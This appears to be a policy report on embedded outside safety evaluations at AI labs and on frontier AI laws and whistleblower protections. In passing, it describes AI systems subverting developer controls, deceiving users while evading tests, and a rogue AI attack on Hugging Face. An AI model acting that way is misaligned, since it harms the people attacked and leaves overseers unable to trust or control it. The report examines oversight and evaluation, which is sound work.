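At Anthropic, the six METR evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment. OpenAI's evaluators also work on site but have narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees properly.

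Apollo is one of the groups that can talk to OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off during a test. The evaluator has to tell OpenAI before discussing it further. Many engineers would find that alarming after the company dismissed safety employees during the Hugging Face investigation. If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo can't access the records, Apollo can't publish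 the engineer's claim, but it can tell the public that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

A fair reason for requiring confirmation is that employees can be wrong, and a rumour in an evaluator's report would look like established fact. Requiring permission for the conversation itself is harder to defend, because evaluators often don't know what to ask until somebody tells them. Von Arx said that interviews "help you find your blind spots".

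OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list. It also said there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce says its current access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two organizations haven't settled the details.

OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, which he notes the company's announcement didn't mention. Based on the published terms, both of his assessments are right.

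### Apollo's complaint

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo accused OpenAI of narrowing the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

OpenAI says the pilot gives Apollo access to models, training records and monitoring information, along with computing power and staff help. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said in November that they were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

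Both descriptions may be accurate, because OpenAI has listed the kinds of evidence Apollo can see, while Meinke complained about how much of a model's development that evidence covers. Apollo could have excellent records of one stage of training and none of the others.

How much this matters depends on which question Apollo is trying to answer. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), there are four:

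1. Does training give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls?
2. Can tests provoke a model into doing so?
3. Has a model done so while OpenAI's staff were using it?
4. Could OpenAI detect the reasoning behind such an attempt?

Partial access most limits an evaluator's ability to answer the first question. If a model went through ten stages of training, and a harmful incentive was equally likely to arise in any one of them, an evaluator who saw only one stage would miss it nine times out of ten. Finding a bad incentive in that stage would still be informative, but finding none would be only weak evidence about the model as a whole. Researchers at Nightingale have warned that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

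Apollo can at least tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, because it insisted on the right to do so, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, OpenAI could have advertised four months of outside scrutiny, and readers couldn't have known how little of the training Apollo had examined. The pilot has more than three months left, so OpenAI still has time to widen the access before Apollo writes its conclusions.

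### A METR review from start to finish

METR's spring 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows what an evaluator can do with moderate access. In February, Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic was concerned that an AI able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress dangerously.

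Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them, decided that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

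METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes what the reviewers could see. Anthropic gave a small team the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether its research was speeding up. METR also had material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a previous report. METR and Anthropic discussed this material on a shared Slack channel.

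METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- The survey announced that Anthropic would use it to rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards reassuring answers.
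- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any pressure to reconsider ran in one direction. METR had no reason to think that the pressure was strong, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

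METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two final versions on 27 April. One judged the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR dropped its criticism of the miscounted answer and one minor point. METR published both versions in May and recommended that people read the original version (METR, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither.

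The direct effect on the report was small. Anthropic was expected to correct a sentence about one person's answer, but it couldn't fix the survey's design afterward. METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and offer an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking other signs of faster progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate". It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available before a release. METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have judged some of the problems critical. A company that wants an evaluator's agreement before it releases a model will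 have to supply much better evidence.

### More access, more redaction

METR saw far more information for its autumn review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a more serious disagreement with Anthropic than one over a miscounted survey answer.

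In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so the public saw less of the reasoning. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

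This concern is reasonable. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing the details could make the race between companies faster and more dangerous. It would also help Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same redactions, and a reader can't tell which mattered more.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. It also said that much of the undisclosed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what it showed as a whole.

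That uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, readers would lose little by relying on METR's judgment. But experts could reasonably disagree about it, so readers would benefit from hearing other experts' views, which the redactions prevent.

In the spring Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's review, but METR had seen much less. Some trade-off between access and publication is probably unavoidable, because companies will show outsiders their most sensitive material only if it stays secret. Anthropic could partly make up for this secrecy by letting a second evaluator read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion. This would work like the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors if the second evaluator had different funders and training from METR.

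### How much assurance does this provide?

Companies and journalists use "independent evaluation" for anything from a few days with a finished model to months inside a company. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to make the differences clear. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At higher levels, they have deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, they check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

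Under the proposal, level 1 is a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody has officially rated the current agreements, but their terms suggest roughly which level each one fits.

Transluce's six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests look like level 1. So does Apollo's pilot if its access stays as narrow as Meinke described. The pilot would come closer to level 2 with the access OpenAI listed in November, because Apollo would study training and internal use as well as the model's behaviour. Anthropic's agreement with METR is the best candidate for level 2, since the evaluators work inside the company and have already used its private data to challenge one of its conclusions.

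None of the five comes near level 4. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and in the spring METR had to rely on Anthropic's summaries of important conversations. If a company wanted to hide something, it could leave it out of the summary or refuse the request. Evaluators would need to choose their own samples from the company's records and have a way to confirm the records were complete. Companies would find this intrusive, but financial auditors already check a client's bank balance with the bank instead of asking the client.

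Evaluators also need the skill to use their access. Anthropic says it looks for evaluators who have expertise in assessing advanced models, understand how tests go wrong, and are independent, which rules out holding shares in the company. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

If each company decides for itself which evaluators are qualified, it could reject a demanding one as inexperienced. The European Union has started to set an outside standard. Companies that sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to use qualified external evaluators for models that could cause large-scale harm. Under the code, evaluators should know the relevant field, have experience testing models and be able to keep information secure.

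The code allows exceptions, including one for a company that searches early and can't find anyone qualified. A strict definition of "qualified" could therefore leave some models with no outside evaluator, while a loose one would let in people who miss serious problems. The AI Office could reduce both risks by keeping a public list of groups that meet its standard in each field, such as biology or cybersecurity. It would then be hard for a company to claim that nobody was qualified without explaining why it had rejected everyone on the list.

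### When the evaluator and the company disagree

None of these agreements lets an evaluator stop a release. METR can publish its view that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, but Anthropic's managers decide how to respond. NPR reported that METR's study of research at Anthropic raised concern in the field about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation. Publication can therefore have consequences, but they come slowly compared with a release planned for next week.

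An evaluator can also withdraw. Apollo could leave OpenAI in protest at its narrow access, which would embarrass the company, as the resignations from Axon's ethics board embarrassed Axon. But Apollo would lose the access it has, and OpenAI could replace it with a group that complained less. If Apollo stays, OpenAI can keep citing its presence as evidence of openness. Apollo would have more bargaining power if it announced in advance which refusals would make it leave, because OpenAI would then know the consequence before refusing.

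Transluce has the clearest route of appeal. It takes a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive its unredacted report. The committee can halt a release, and this arrangement gives it a source of information outside the company.

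The public would learn of Transluce's findings later than the committee. Suppose that in January Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users and that OpenAI's own tests miss the deception. Transluce can tell the committee everything. But if the committee lets the release go ahead, Transluce can't publish the results before release day, because the model is internal-only until then.

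## What must a lab disclose by law, and who protects staff who speak up?

Transluce's contract with OpenAI determines what Transluce can publish and when. By contrast, laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to explain how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents. These laws cover very few labs, and much of what those labs report goes only to officials. The public often has to rely on employees for the rest, and the law protects only some of those employees, depending on whom they tell.

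### Which labs the laws reach

California's main AI safety law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Because affiliates count, Google DeepMind can't avoid the heavier duties on large developers by training its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

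New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

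The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. A developer can show that it complies by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission |
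| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it yearly | The same, but it must go into detail | Signatories of the code send one to the Commission's AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; the code's deadlines run from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
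| Outside assessment | Describe the approach to using outside assessors; no audit required | The same | The code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

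Most small labs fall outside all three, because they can't afford that much computing. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million. Reaching the EU's threshold would cost a tenth of that, about $14 million. MIRI's whole budget was about $2 million a year when Open Philanthropy reviewed it.

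In California, a group that fine-tunes someone else's very large model isn't a frontier developer, because the law counts only the computing power that the developer itself used. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. In the EU, a small lab that releases a general-purpose model may still have lighter duties, such as summarising its training data.

A lab with donated computers and little revenue could train a model above the American threshold. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not face the fines in SB 53 or the main fines in the RAISE Act, which apply only to large developers.

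Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can read unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid theirs before the reform.

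### What officials learn and what the public learns

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary whenever it releases a new frontier model, covering the catastrophic risks it assessed, what it found and how far outsiders were involved. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

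The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from such use every three months. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must give lawmakers an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. Because there are so few companies, the office may have to leave out almost everything interesting to keep them anonymous. SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a lab or halt a model.

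New York will at least make it easier to find out who owns the company that developed a model. Large developers must register with the state's financial regulator and name their significant owners and a contact person for official questions. The regulator can also write further reporting rules.

SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that an AI system can break into another company without triggering a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face, the law's first big test, was not covered, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls,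 but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices may matter well beyond the state.

The European Commission can investigate for itself. Under draft rules from March 2026, its evaluators could examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and get any access the developer's employees have. They could also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they were testing. None of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI has access like that. But the draft did not require the Commission to publish its findings. Uuk (2026) asked for published summaries in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation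 on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks.

### How a published framework becomes enforceable

Safety frameworks are documents like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties.

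SB 53 lists the topics that a company's framework must cover but leaves most of the commitments to the company, so a more specific promise carries more legal risk. Suppose a framework promises that two outside groups will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company could face a fine if it released a model that only one group had tested. If the framework had said only that the company "may consult outside experts where appropriate", the same release would not violate it.

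There is still a good case for starting with mandatory transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends it because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that required particular tests in 2025 might have made companies keep running them after they stopped being useful.

Companies were writing vague safety frameworks before they could be fined for breaking them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

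These scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Still, a company that matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could evidently promise more just by adopting commitments others have already made.

The fines are probably too small to do much about this. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion would be $900 million. In California, the embarrassment of a state lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine. A company can also break the law by lying about its framework, even a vague one, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

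### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has had a voluntary Preparedness Framework for years. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain calls the new one "watered-down" and identifies several differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
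| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outsiders on evaluations and tests of its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who assesses threats and safeguards | Its Safety Advisory Group | The group doesn't have this responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The critics' comparison includes no explanation from OpenAI. A company lawyer could reasonably advise keeping the legal document close to what the law requires, while staff follow a more ambitious policy that they can revise quickly. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework in force and paused some training in August when its model Astra approached the critical level in hacking.

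The danger is that California can't directly enforce OpenAI's better promises. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to update the framework before any model reached a critical level, so that suitable safeguards would be ready. By September, OpenAI had designated Astra as critical in hacking without making the update, according to Not For Private Gain. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, that lapse would not by itself lead to a fine.

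The weak coverage of internal models is also hard to reconcile with the law. California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A short passage might satisfy SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The RAISE Act requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so OpenAI may have to say more from January.

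### What a stock listing adds

A company that lists its shares in the United States must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, describe the main risks to its business, and promptly announce certain important events. Anthropic took on these duties when it listed, and OpenAI will too if it goes public. Charities' filings and PBCs' benefit statements rarely contain anywhere near this much financial detail.

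Investors can sue over misleading statements. If a prospectus contains a serious falsehood, people who bought shares in the offering can generally claim compensation from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors can also be liable unless they show that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement, which encourages them to ask awkward questions before they sign. For most later statements, investors have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

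Suppose a listed AI company tells investors that it monitors all its dangerous tests when the monitors are off. Its AI agents then attack a hospital's computers, and the share price falls by a fifth. Shareholders could sue over the false statement. The hospital's patients would have to sue under a different law, because securities law compensates investors for losses on their shares.

A company must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a danger to the public may not qualify if it is unlikely to cost the company much. The company can also describe a possible catastrophe in general terms. A prospectus might warn that "our models could cause serious harm", which would be true of almost any leading developer and tell readers little about the latest model. A listing can still bring useful facts to light, as when Anthropic published its trust agreement after keeping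 it secret for three years.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees often know about a problem long before it appears in a filing, if it ever does. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face.

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. That year the company dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise.

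The following month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the whistleblowers called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The agreements would explain the lack of detail, but readers still could not judge whether the concerns were justified.

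### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with similar duties who can investigate or fix the problem.

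Suppose a safety engineer finds that nobody is monitoring a test that could let a model escape its developer's control. If she reasonably believes this could cause a catastrophe, SB 53 protects her when she tells the attorney general, but not when she tells a journalist or an outside evaluator.

These rules don't cover a colleague in sales who learns the same thing. He can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Leaving the test unmonitored is more likely to be illegal if the company's framework promised to monitor it. A vague framework therefore makes it harder to fine the company and harder for employees to report a danger safely.

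Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. An employee who does qualify still has a strong position in court, so "illusion" slightly overstates the problem. She need only show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

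Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on any investigation. Directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for allegations against themselves. This gives the board some information that the chief executive hasn't filtered.

The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois's protections resemble California's and start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's general whistleblower rules are broader, covering contractors and former employees who report breaches of the AI Act, and sometimes people who go public.

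Businesses that build products on a large model can complain to the Commission about its developer, but they have less protection. Uuk warned that a developer could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access, and that the draft rules did not explicitly require a complainant's identity to be kept secret.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first public explanation came from unnamed sources. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

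Korbak said the organisation in his case was METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR" was his job, he said, and he had received no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had made staff more afraid to disagree openly.

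OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported the same basic disagreement.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle documents too. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI asked him to help an outside investigator and then fired him over how he did it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about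 their safety incidents.

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a disclosure to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also warned managers about a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them over the sensitive information alone.

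Clearer permission would have helped both sides. When a company invites an evaluator in, it could tell staff in writing which records they may share and whom to ask about the rest. OpenAI partly does this by listing the employees Apollo can interview, but the list gives everyone else more reason to keep quiet.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law imposes comparable duties on AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but taking part is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins.

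Members of both parties have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a separate bill in May 2025 that would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations. Neither is law. If Congress passed only the first, it might suspend parts of SB 53 without giving staff any new protection.
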